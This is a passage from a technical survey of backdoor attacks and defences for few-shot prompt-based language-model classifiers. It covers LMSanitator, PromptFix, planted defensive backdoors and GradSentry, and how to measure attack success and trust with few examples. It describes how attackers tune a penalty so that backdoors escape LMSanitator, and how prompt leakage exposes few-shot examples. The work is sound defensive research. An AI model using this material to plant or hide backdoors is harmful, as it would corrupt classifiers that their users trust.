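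MDP's published false rejection rates vary much less than they should if the thresholds were set with only 32 examples. In 21 of the 25 pairs, the rate on the test set was within half a point of the 5% allowance. Xi and colleagues report averages over five training sets, and on the two-class tasks such an average should typically miss 5% by nearly two points. They also report results for allowances of 0.5% and 1%, which are too small to set with 32 examples because a single example is already 3% of the total. Their thresholds may therefore come from a larger body of clean text. They also chose other settings by searching for the best one, which a user could not do without triggered inputs. Someone who applied MDP with only 32 examples should expect less predictable results than the published ones.

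Even a detector that achieves 5% on both error rates produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 contains a trigger. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are triggered and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

or about 1 in 54. If 1 input in 10 were triggered, as could happen during a spam campaign, the share would be 68%. The same detector can thus be useful to one user and a nuisance to another.

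How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on what the system does with the flagged message. Blocking 5% of legitimate messages would be unacceptable in most applications, but sending them to a second classifier with a different base model might cause little trouble. *SpecGuard* recommends this kind of further check.

If 1 input in 1,000 is triggered, the false rejection rate would have to fall to around 0.1% for about half of the alarms to be real. Setting such a threshold takes thousands of clean texts. Many few-shot users have that much text but lack labels, which neither STRIP nor MDP needs to set its threshold. They could use the inputs that the classifier has already received, though an attacker may have sent some of those. Among 2,000 past inputs, about two would contain a trigger. Those two would barely move a 5% threshold, which is set from the 100 highest scores, but a 0.1% threshold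 depends on only the two highest, which could both be the attacker's.

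## Removing a backdoor from a model or prompt

A detector that screens inputs leaves the backdoor in place, so the user has to keep running the detector for as long as the classifier is in use. The user could instead remove the backdoor, disable it or replace the part that contains it. Each option relies on something trustworthy, which may be some ordinary text, a few labelled examples, the training process or the base model, depending on the method.

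### LMSanitator: searching for outputs instead of triggers

Of these defenses, LMSanitator needs the least, only clean, unlabeled sentences. Wei and colleagues designed it for users who suspect that their base model has a backdoor. Older tools try to reconstruct the trigger by looking for words that push a classifier towards one class. That search is hard because words are discrete, so it cannot move gradually from one word to the next.

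BToP and similar attacks force the model's output vector to a fixed target whenever a trigger appears, and LMSanitator looks for those targets. A trigger of this kind has two effects. It moves the output far from where the text alone would have put it, and it moves different texts to almost the same place. The search works as follows:

1. The user inserts seven trainable vectors at a random position in clean sentences. The model stays frozen.
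2. Training adjusts the seven vectors so that the model's output moves as far as possible from its output for the plain sentence, and so that different sentences give similar outputs.
3. When both happen, the user records the output and starts again from different words, with a penalty that discourages the search from returning to outputs it has already found.
4. The user discards results that depend on vectors outside the range of real words, and results where the outputs still vary between sentences. Clean models can produce both.

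With the default settings, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F(x \oplus s),\,F(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{div} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_P$$

where $F$ is the model's output vector, $s$ is the seven inserted vectors, and MSE is the mean squared difference. $\mathcal{L}_{div}$ is low when different sentences give similar outputs, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the penalty for returning to a known output.

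Wei and colleagues compared LMSanitator with PICCOLO, a tool that reconstructs triggers, on 12 backdoored models. PICCOLO recovered none of the true triggers, while LMSanitator found at least one planted output in every model.

In a larger test on 960 models, LMSanitator classified 92.8% correctly. It wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean models and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Of those 40 misses, 27 were among the 120 backdoored RoBERTa-large models. LMSanitator missed only one of the 120 models with a BToP backdoor, the kind that targets the blank in a prompt. BToP may have been an easy case, because Wei and colleagues tuned the search on models they had backdoored with BToP.

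A longer search looks for every planted output, or target vector. Across 42 models of 12 types, it found 239 of the 252 target vectors. It also found 11 of the 12 in two backdoored models released online with NeuBA, BToP's predecessor.

### Screening with the recovered outputs

A user who finds a backdoor can discard the model or keep it and screen its inputs. LMSanitator compares the signs of the numbers in the model's output vector with those in each recovered target, and flags the input if more than 80% match. Triggered inputs usually matched on over 90% of the numbers and clean ones on less than 70%. LMSanitator then deletes words from a flagged text, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears, and classifies what remains. MDP only flags the input.

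Wei and colleagues tested this on 72 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 of them and stayed above 15% in five. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the screen any target vectors that the search had missed. In real use, a trigger tied to a missing vector could still get past the screen.

The screen also relies on prompt tuning keeping the model's weights frozen, which keeps triggered outputs close to the attacker's targets. A user who fine-tunes the model could instead run each text through the original downloaded model first. Wei and colleagues tried this as an alternative for prompt tuning, and it roughly doubled the running time. It should work however later training changes the classifier, but they did not test it with fine-tuning.

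### Attackers who know about LMSanitator

An attacker can plant fewer triggers, which gives the search fewer targets. With a single planted output, LMSanitator still detected at least 97% of the backdoored models on three architectures, but only 77% to 80% on RoBERTa-large.

A more effective countermeasure is to train the backdoor so that triggered outputs no longer gather in one place. Wei and colleagues added a penalty for gathering and increased its weight step by step. The table shows results for RoBERTa-base on AG News.

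| Attack | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| POR | 6 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| POR | 7 | 88% | 41% | 3% |
| BToP | 10 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| BToP | 70 | 87% | 86% | 63% |
| BToP | 80 | 85% | 32% | 0% |

Evasion therefore weakens the attack but does not make it harmless. With a penalty weight of 7, POR changed 41% of answers and LMSanitator detected almost none of the models. The attacker lost control over the result, since a given trigger produced its intended label only 18% of the time. That matters little to an attacker who only wants spam to be classified as something else and can send it again.

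LMSanitator also assumes that a backdoor forces the output to a fixed vector. Wei and colleagues did not test it against NOTABLE, an attack that trains the model to predict particular words instead.

If the base model is clean but the soft prompt is poisoned, LMSanitator should find no backdoor, which would be correct for the model but misleading about the classifier. A user could repeat the search with the downloaded prompt attached, but it might still miss the backdoor, because a poisoned prompt only needs to make the target class's label word likely, and many different output vectors can do that. TrojFSP's trigger is a sentence structure, which would be hard to imitate with seven inserted vectors. Wei and colleagues treat poisoned prompts as a separate problem and point out that users can easily train their own prompts.

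### PromptFix: one prompt attacks while another repairs

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, start from a finished classifier that contains a backdoor and a few labelled examples that the user trusts. They leave the classifier frozen and train two sets of vectors. One imitates the most damaging trigger it can find, and the other, the fixing prompt, learns to cancel its effect. The objective is

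$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,w\,\ell\big(f(p\oplus x),\,y\big)\;-\;\min_{s}\,\ell\big(f(p\oplus s\oplus x),\,t\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the fixing prompt, $s$ is the imitation trigger, $t$ is the target class, and $w$ sets how much clean accuracy counts. The first term keeps the answers to clean texts correct. In the second, $s$ tries to make the model answer $t$, and $p$ tries to prevent it.

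If the imitation trigger makes the model give "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a negative review, the inner loss is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05. A fixing prompt that lowers the probability to 0.2 raises this loss to about 1.61. The next step is to search for a new imitation trigger that works despite the fixing prompt, and the two steps alternate for 25 rounds. In practice, the fixing prompt is trained to restore the correct label, and an extra penalty keeps the model's internal vector for a clean text close to its original value. The user does not need to know the target class, because the method can try each class and choose the one with the strongest and steadiest signs of a backdoor.

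The main test used 100 backdoored review classifiers from the TrojAI detection competition. Zhang and colleagues compared PromptFix with DBS, which reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model to ignore it. They repeated the test with film reviews, although the classifiers were trained on Amazon product reviews. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The number of examples is apparently per class.

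| Examples | Reviews | DBS | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Products | 88.4%, 91.1% | 88.4%, 91.1% |
| 2 | Products | 64.1%, 12.3% | 75.9%, 15.9% |
| 4 | Products | 71.2%, 10.6% | 75.2%, 10.6% |
| 2 | Films | 67.1%, 18.8% | 72.8%, 16.7% |
| 4 | Films | 71.5%, 12.0% | 73.6%, 10.9% |
| 8 | Films | 79.6%, 8.4% | 77.9%, 4.9% |

The 15.9% average is probably a misprint for 16.9%, because Zhang and colleagues give rates of 16.4% and 18.1% for the two groups of triggers it covers.

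PromptFix keeps more accuracy than DBS when examples are very scarce, but it still loses about 13 points. More examples may not recover this loss. On ten of the models, raising the number of examples from 2 to 20 per class cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 6.8%, but clean accuracy stayed at about 81%. A weaker repair loses less accuracy. With one vector in the fixing prompt instead of ten, accuracy on these models was 87.3%, but the attack still succeeded 56.2% of the time.

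When attacks are rare, a 13-point loss in accuracy causes far more errors than the repair prevents. If 1 input in 1,000 contains a trigger, the repair prevents about 0.8 errors per 1,000 inputs and causes about 130 new ones. The repair makes sense only if triggered inputs are common or a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

PromptFix reduced accuracy much less on BERT classifiers for SST-2, by less than 1.5 points for four of five attacks. Zhang and colleagues used half the learning rate there, which may partly explain the difference. But PromptFix also removed the backdoors less completely. The success rate fell from 100% to 12.9% for EP, which changes only the trigger word's vector, and from 90.8% to 55.9% for an attack triggered by sentence structure. For SOS, whose trigger needs several words together, the success rate was still 72.1% after the repair.

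Zhang and colleagues also explain how to train a fixing prompt and a task prompt together, so that a user could adapt and repair a suspect base model at the same time. They name BToP as a reason to do this but report no results for it. PromptFix could in principle also counter a poisoned soft prompt, since it treats the whole classifier as frozen, but its weak result on sentence structure suggests that it would struggle against TrojFSP.

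### Using a persistent backdoor to expose itself

Fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters, such as LoRA and soft prompts, leave a backdoor in the base model in place. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) use this to detect triggered texts in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They train a second, similarly small adaptation of the suspect base model with randomly assigned labels. This adaptation learns nothing useful about the task, so its predictions on clean texts have low confidence. A triggered text still activates the backdoor in the frozen weights and produces a high-confidence prediction, which identifies the text as triggered.

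This method screens inputs but does not repair the model. Because the labels are random, a user could train the detector on unlabelled text. With only 32 texts, the detector might become confident only because it has memorised the random labels. The method also does not protect against a poisoned soft prompt, because the detector does not use that prompt.

### Planting a second backdoor

Two 2026 methods for larger models begin by adding another backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor with their own trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They expect this to weaken the attacker's backdoor too, if both use the same internal mechanisms.

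To check this, they measured how each trigger changed the model's internal vectors. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the changes pointed in similar directions even when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

They then tested the defence on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reduced the backdoor's success rate on harmful requests from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%. Planting the second backdoor seems to matter, because training the Llama model on refusals alone left success rates of 24% to 88%. General helpfulness ratings changed little for Llama and Qwen but fell by about half a point out of 10 for Mistral.

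The defender doesn't need to find the trigger but does need to know the attacker's goal. When the defender's backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's backdoor made it give harmful answers, the attacker's backdoor still worked 48% to 84% of the time. This may be less of a problem for classifiers, where the attacker's possible goals are usually the classes and a defender could plant one backdoor for each. Iwahana and colleagues did not test classification or an attacker who knows about the defence.

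In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the defender does not need to know the attacker's goal. The defender is a developer who trains a model to follow instructions, using data that may be poisoned. The developer adds four triggers to the data, each paired with a nonsense phrase and placed in 1% of the examples. Training partly merges the attacker's trigger with the developer's, so one sometimes produces the other's response. The developer then trains the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the four triggers, and rewards it for preferring the normal answer to the nonsense.

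Across 16 tests on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from between 36% and 96% to at most 3.7%. Kim and Lee report an accuracy loss of under 7%, but this is relative to the poisoned model, not one trained on clean data. A Qwen model trained on clean data followed 90.4% of instructions correctly, while the defended versions followed between 76.6% and 88.9%.

On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, four planted triggers reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% or less, but with six it was between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything unusual. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger could not measure this failure directly.

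The two papers seem to disagree about whether removing one backdoor affects another with a different goal. This may be because they tested different kinds of requests. Kim and Lee's triggers and the attacker's all appeared in ordinary instructions. In the failed test by Iwahana and colleagues, the defender trained on ordinary requests, while the attacker's backdoor applied to harmful ones. The training methods also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

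### Filtering training examples by their gradients

If the base model is trustworthy and the examples are not, the user can try to remove the poison before training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient that each example produces in the model's output layer. This gradient is a large matrix that describes how the example would change the layer. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ measure how much of the change lies in each of several independent directions. The method takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares $p_j$, and calculates

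$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn both the task and the trigger from them. The method discards examples that score above a threshold, set at the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups. If there are too few examples to show a dip, the threshold is 0.7.

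GradSentry was tested by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and the attack success rate fell to zero. On one dataset, WebQA, its F1 score was only about 70% because it also discarded roughly 9% of the clean examples, but the model's accuracy was about the same as without filtering.

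The method is unlikely to work for a classifier that fills a single blank. When the loss covers only the answer, as is usual, the gradient that comes directly from the output layer is

$$G = \sum_{i} (q_i - e_i)\,h_i^{\top}$$

with one term for each token of the answer. Here $q_i$ is the model's predicted probabilities, $e_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and $h_i$ is the model's vector at that position. Each term on its own has just one non-zero singular value. With one blank there is only one term, so every example scores practically zero, whether or not it is poisoned.

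Answer length may also explain the good results, because a longer answer adds more terms to the formula and can raise the score by itself. The poisoned answers in these tests ended with an invitation to click a link, which made them longer. Poisoned answers of the same length as clean ones would be a harder test. Zhao and colleagues designed the filter for generated text, where answers of many tokens are normal.

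### What a few-shot user could run

| Method | What the user must trust | Clean data | Computing | Practical with 32 examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, LMSanitator | Some ordinary text | 2,000 unlabelled sentences | For RoBERTa-large, 16 minutes to check and 11 hours for a full search | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, PromptFix | The labelled examples | 2 to 20 examples, apparently per class | Under an hour | Yes, with a possible loss of accuracy |
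| Iwahana and colleagues, second backdoor | Their guess about the attacker's goal | Three sets of 200 examples | Under 9 minutes for 7 to 8 billion parameters | Perhaps, with added public data |
| Kim and Lee, defensive triggers | The instruction-tuning process | 128 examples, besides 52,000 unchecked ones | Three passes over the 52,000 examples | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, GradSentry | The base model | None | 20 to 50 milliseconds per example | It runs, but not usefully with one blank |

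The times for the first three methods are for a single graphics card. All five methods require access to the model's weights, so users who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use them.

LMSanitator suits few-shot users best because the text it needs does not have to come from their task. Wei and colleagues took their 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Kim and Lee's method is for the organisation that trains the model, and it does not scale down to a small dataset, since 1% of 32 examples is less than one example.

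With any of these methods, users cannot directly check that a repair worked, because they still have no triggered inputs to test it on. They can measure how much PromptFix lowers accuracy, but not how well it protects them. A user who applies it to a clean classifier may lose accuracy without any benefit.

### Replacing the suspect part

Discarding a backdoored model or prompt and starting again is often simpler than repairing it, especially for few-shot users, because adapting a model with 32 examples takes little time.

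A suspect soft prompt is the easiest part to replace. The user can delete it and train a new one on their own examples, as Wei and colleagues recommend. The new prompt may be less accurate, because the original publisher could have used thousands of training examples. A user with only a few examples may do better with prompt-based fine-tuning and a plain template, which was more accurate than a soft prompt on SST-2.

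Replacing the prompt helps only if the backdoor was in the prompt. The BadPrompt attack also changes the model's weights, so a user who received the prompt and the model from the same source should replace both.

If a base model is suspect, the user can download the original developer's release and adapt that instead. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published shows whether the file has been altered since. The original release may still contain a backdoor if an attacker poisoned its training text. LMSanitator can search the release for planted outputs, but its tests do not cover backdoors created by poisoned training text.

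It is best for users to replace examples and demonstrations from strangers with their own. If they can't, they can check the labels and put the plain texts into a single template, which defeats ProAttack but not a trigger inside the texts.

A user who replaces every part still has to accept inputs from strangers, and adversarial triggers work on the official release too.

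## Measuring trustworthiness with few examples

A user who has replaced or repaired every suspect part must still decide how far to trust the classifier, often with only a few dozen labelled examples. Published attack success rates are hard to use as a starting point because papers count successes in different ways.

### Three ways to count a success

For BToP, Xu and colleagues take the inputs that the classifier gets right without a trigger, and count an attack as successful if any trigger in the set changes the answer. Cai and colleagues also measure BadPrompt's success rate on correctly classified inputs, but give each input a single trigger. For PPT, Du and colleagues add the trigger to inputs from outside the target class and count how many the model assigns to that class, without checking whether it classified them correctly beforehand.

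In this example, an attacker uses two triggers, A and B, against a film review classifier, with "positive" as the target class. The table shows the classifier's answers for eight reviews.

| Review | True class | No trigger | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
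| 4 | Negative | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 5 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 6 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 7 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 8 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |

Without a trigger, the classifier gets six reviews right (all but 4 and 8). Trigger A or B changes the answer for four of those six, so BToP's count gives 67%. Trigger A alone changes the answer only for reviews 1 and 2, so BadPrompt's count gives two out of six, or 33%. PPT's count covers the four negative reviews. With trigger A, the classifier calls three of them positive, which gives 75%, even though it already got one of the three, review 4, wrong without a trigger.

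It is easy to measure how far PPT's count is from a real effect, because the same count can be made without a backdoor. Here, that count is 25% with no trigger. Du and colleagues publish a baseline of this kind, using a clean prompt and triggered inputs, which readers can compare with PPT's count.

BadPrompt's definition has a different problem, which is that it doesn't match the reported results. It counts only changed answers, and a trigger that pushes reviews towards "positive" cannot change the answer for a review the classifier already calls positive. A perfect attack would therefore score about 50% on balanced data, yet Cai and colleagues report rates of up to 99.2%. They also report 100% for two older attacks whose classifiers always predicted the target class, although the definition would give these a rate of zero because their answers never change. The published figures are probably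 the share of triggered inputs classified as the target class, as in PPT.

None of these rates measures how closely an input has to match the trigger. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, adds a false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a wrong trigger that the model still assigns to the target class. On tweets, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, an attack called GBTL succeeded on 99.5% of inputs with the real trigger and 4.0% of inputs with a false one. Another attack, CBA, scored 100% on both. A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is more likely to activate by accident while the user is testing, so the user is more likely to find it.

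### How noticeable is the trigger?

An attacker's trigger has to look harmless if a person will read the text, but not if it only has to get past software such as a spam filter. Liu and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed the text's meaning, using a similarity score, and its perplexity. They found that both measures stayed fairly stable for GBTL and a simple rare-word attack, and varied more for CBA and the UBA attack.

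Perplexity detects a stray "cf" in a film review, which leaves the meaning unchanged. It can miss a fluent extra sentence that changes the meaning, which the similarity score is better suited to detect. Even together, the two measures don't replace human evaluation, because inserting "not" can reverse a review while barely affecting its perplexity, and the similarity score may still be high. Both measures also compare a text before and after someone inserts words, so they do not apply to ProAttack, which uses the template itself as the trigger.

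Attackers often have to make a trigger more noticeable to make it more effective. When Cai and colleagues varied BadPrompt's triggers from one to six tokens, longer triggers generally worked better and clean accuracy hardly changed. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger's length and form.

### What 32 examples can establish

Suppose a user tests a classifier on 32 examples that played no part in training it and gets 29 right. The observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ is 90.6%. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, gives

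$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad n = 32,\; z = 1.96$$

or roughly 76% to 97%. The classifier could be wrong on one input in four or one in thirty. Narrowing the interval to about one point either side of 90% would take some 3,500 examples.

Comparing two classifiers on the same examples is slightly easier, because examples that both get right or both get wrong can be ignored. Suppose a user compares a classifier built on a suspect base model with one built on a trusted copy. The suspect classifier gets $d$ examples wrong that the trusted one gets right, and the reverse never happens. If the two were equally accurate, a split this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of $2 \times 0.5^d$, which is 6.3% for five examples and 3.1% for six. On 32 examples, the suspect classifier would therefore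 have to be about 19 percentage points worse for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Most effective attacks reduce accuracy by far less than that.

A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a classifier fails on a share $f$ of inputs, it passes 32 random trials with probability $(1-f)^{32}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 8.9\%$$

so a user who sees no failures can rule out rates above about 9%, with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

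These limits apply to failures on inputs like those in the test, but an attacker picks inputs unlike them. If a backdoored classifier and a clean one give the same answers whenever the trigger is absent, they are equally likely to pass a test without the trigger, so passing is no evidence of whether a classifier has a backdoor. A user who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before such a test should still think so afterwards.

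Testing random phrases helps only a little. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 32 random ones would include a particular single-token trigger less than 0.1% of the time. Someone with access to the model could try every token on ten texts, in about 500,000 runs, which ought to expose triggers like BToP's. Testing every pair of tokens would take 50,000 times as many runs. The search could also turn up adversarial triggers, so a hit would show that the classifier is unsafe but not that anyone had tampered with it.

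### Which 32 examples?

The interval of 76% to 97% is for one finished classifier. Training on 32 other labelled examples would produce a different classifier, possibly with quite different accuracy. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, trained a method called ADAPET on four different sets of 32 examples for each of eight tasks. When they chose its settings using only those examples, accuracy on the sentence-pair task RTE averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points across the four sets. The standard deviation on BoolQ was 2.4 points.

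Papers often hide this variation by averaging. Cai and colleagues report means over five training sets, which is sensible for comparing methods but doesn't show what a single user might get. Error bars can also reflect other sources of variation, such as the four templates in Xu and colleagues' results. Their clean classifiers averaged 76.8% on fake news, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 87.1% on AG News, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the choice of template mattered much more on fake news.

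Training on a few examples sometimes fails, and a user can detect this without extra labels. Schick and Schütze (2022), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, restart training with a different random seed if the model gets fewer than half of its training examples right, or if it predicts the same class for every training example and every unlabelled text. The second check would have caught the older backdoor attacks that collapsed in Cai and colleagues' tests, but not a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact.

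### Choosing a prompt without extra labels

Examples used to choose a prompt no longer give a fair estimate of its accuracy. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 85% and make their mistakes independently. If the user tries all ten on 32 examples and keeps the best, its score will average about 94%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

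Perez and colleagues argue that this problem affects much of the research on few-shot learning. In many papers, researchers train a model on a handful of examples but use a large held-out set to choose the prompt, the number of training steps or the design of the method itself. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning and say that it should not count as few-shot, because the extra labels could have been used for training. Under their definition of true few-shot learning, every choice must be based on the few examples, so they count the common split of 16 training and 16 validation examples per class as 32 examples per class.

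They tested two ways of choosing a prompt from $N$ examples. Cross-validation scores each example $k$ after showing the model all the others. Minimum description length (MDL) goes through the examples in order and shows the model only the earlier ones:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell(k \mid \text{all others}), \qquad \text{MDL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell(k \mid 1, \ldots, k-1)$$

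Here $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer. The user picks the prompt with the lowest score.

Perez and colleagues tried this on nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, using in-context learning with five examples. The models had to complete 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate on average than the best ones. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

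The results were also erratic. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat too large. Perez and colleagues chose the best prompt by its test accuracy and then reported that same accuracy, so the figure benefits from the kind of lucky selection they warn about. Cross-validation also worked poorly for choosing training settings. When they used it to choose two of ADAPET's settings, the average score over eight tasks was 73.0%, compared with 77.2% for the best settings and 73.9% for a random choice, on average.

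Schick and Schütze reply that users do not have to choose a single prompt. In their method, PET, models trained on different prompts jointly label a pool of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier learns from the results. They tested PET with 23 prompts on three datasets, using 10 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. PET consistently beat the best single prompt. Four prompts worked nearly as well as 23, and adding prompts made of random words did little harm, even when they outnumbered the good ones.

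They then ran PET on RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks for which they had no labelled validation or test data. PET came close to non-expert humans on seven. This is good evidence that prompts can work without a large held-out set, but it does not contradict the finding that a few examples don't reliably identify the best prompt, because PET avoids having to choose one. PET also updates the model's weights, whereas the prompt experiments of Perez and colleagues used in-context learning.

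The two sides partly disagree about what a fair test may use. Schick and Schütze worked out good practice on three other datasets before turning to RAFT. Perez and colleagues put methods that draw on other datasets in a separate category and say they should not be compared directly with true few-shot learning. A user can reasonably borrow settings that worked on similar tasks, provided they report accuracy on examples they did not use to make any choice. PET's need for unlabelled text is a more practical limit, although many users who lack labels have plenty of text.

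### Confidence, bias towards a label, and leakage

Accuracy is only part of what a user needs to know. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common measure groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

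where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. With 32 examples, this mostly measures luck. A perfectly calibrated classifier that was 90% confident every time would, in groups of eight, appear about 9 points off on average.

A prompt-based classifier can report high confidence in a label even when the model gives every label word a low probability. If "great" has a probability of 0.015 and "terrible" 0.005, dividing each by their total turns these into 75% and 25%, although other words have a combined probability of 0.98. A user with access to the full probabilities can check for this by adding up those of the label words. High confidence does not rule out a backdoor either, because the attacker trains the model to give the target class a high probability.

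Current AI agents have calibration problems too. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) compared agents' reported confidence on medical, financial and factual questions with a judge model's verdicts on their answers. The two did not match for some combinations of model and dataset. The judge was a small Llama model, so its mistakes could explain some of the mismatch. TrustBench's combined trust score gives the adjusted confidence a weight of 0.3 and runtime checks a weight of 0.7.

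A classifier can also favour one label, and overall accuracy does not show this. In Du and colleagues' baseline, BERT with a clean, untampered soft prompt was 83.8% accurate on the sentence-pair task QNLI, but it put 30.0% of the inputs from one class in the other. If the classes are equal in size and the trigger word had little effect, the error rate on the other class was only about 2.4%, since the two error rates must average 16.2%.

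Few-shot users should look at errors by class, but 32 examples are again too few to show much. Three mistakes spread at random over two classes of 16 would all fall in the same class 23% of the time. Unlabelled text is more useful. A user who expects about half of all reviews to be positive can tell that something is wrong if the classifier labels 80% of 1,000 reviews positive.

Few-shot examples may be confidential, and they can leak. They are part of the prompt, so anything that makes a model repeat its prompt reveals them. The *MetaBackdoor* leak still exposed hidden instructions about 40% of the time after fine-tuning, and any examples stored with those instructions would be at the same risk. An application that returns only a class label reveals much less to an outsider. Fine-tuning removes the examples from the prompt but can leave traces in the weights, such as unusually high confidence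 on training texts.

A user can test for leakage by putting an invented code in one demonstration and trying to extract it. By the same arithmetic as before, 32 failed attempts are still consistent with a 9% success rate for attempts of the same kind, and a more skilled attacker may do better.

### What broad trust benchmarks test

Trust benchmarks test far more than one user could. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), DecodingTrust was one of the first broad benchmarks for commercial models. It appeared in 2023 and tested GPT models for toxic output, stereotypes, robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness. TrustLLM followed in 2024, testing more than a dozen models and adding truthfulness, transparency and accountability. Users have largely replaced the models these benchmarks scored.

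Newer benchmarks often focus on one field. In *SciTrust 2.0*, Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) tested models for scientific work and found that general-purpose commercial models beat science-specialised ones on truthfulness, robustness, safety and ethics. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models on mental-health tasks, including recognising a crisis and protecting private information. It found shortcomings common to general and specialised models.

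For someone who runs a small model locally, *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) is more relevant. It compares Gemma 1.1 7B with five pruned copies, which need less computation because some of their weights are set to zero. The original's overall score was 64.0%, and the copies scored between 53.9% and 61.4%, so a model's published score does not carry over to a compressed copy. The overall score can also hide gains in one area and losses in another. The best copy scored 54.5% on fairness, compared with 44.7% for the original, but its privacy score fell from 60.1% to 52.7%.

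These benchmarks score a model on their own questions, but a few-shot classifier's behaviour also depends on the user's template, label words and 32 examples. A good score is therefore a reason to start with a particular model, though only weak evidence that the finished classifier is trustworthy.

### What backdoor benchmarks test

ELBA-Bench comes closer to the few-shot setting because it includes attacks through demonstrations. It covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. Some of the attacks train a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. The others, including ICLAttack and an attack taken from DecodingTrust, change only the prompt or the material that goes into it.

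Its success rates need careful reading. Liu and colleagues define the rate as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If those inputs include examples that already belong to that class, a trigger that does nothing still scores one divided by the number of classes. Several results for Llama 2 7B Chat are close to that level:

| Dataset | Classes | Expected if the trigger does nothing | ICLAttack | BadNets (rare-word trigger) |
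|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 50% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| SMS spam | 2 | 50% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| AG News | 4 | 25% | 22.5% | 27.4% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 7% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

The pattern suggests BadNets had practically no effect in these tests and ICLAttack had little effect on three of the four datasets. On SMS spam, the classifier under ICLAttack was only 56.8% accurate on clean messages, so the 74.0% may partly reflect a general bias towards the target class. In the example with eight reviews, this way of counting would give 88% with trigger A and 50% with no trigger.

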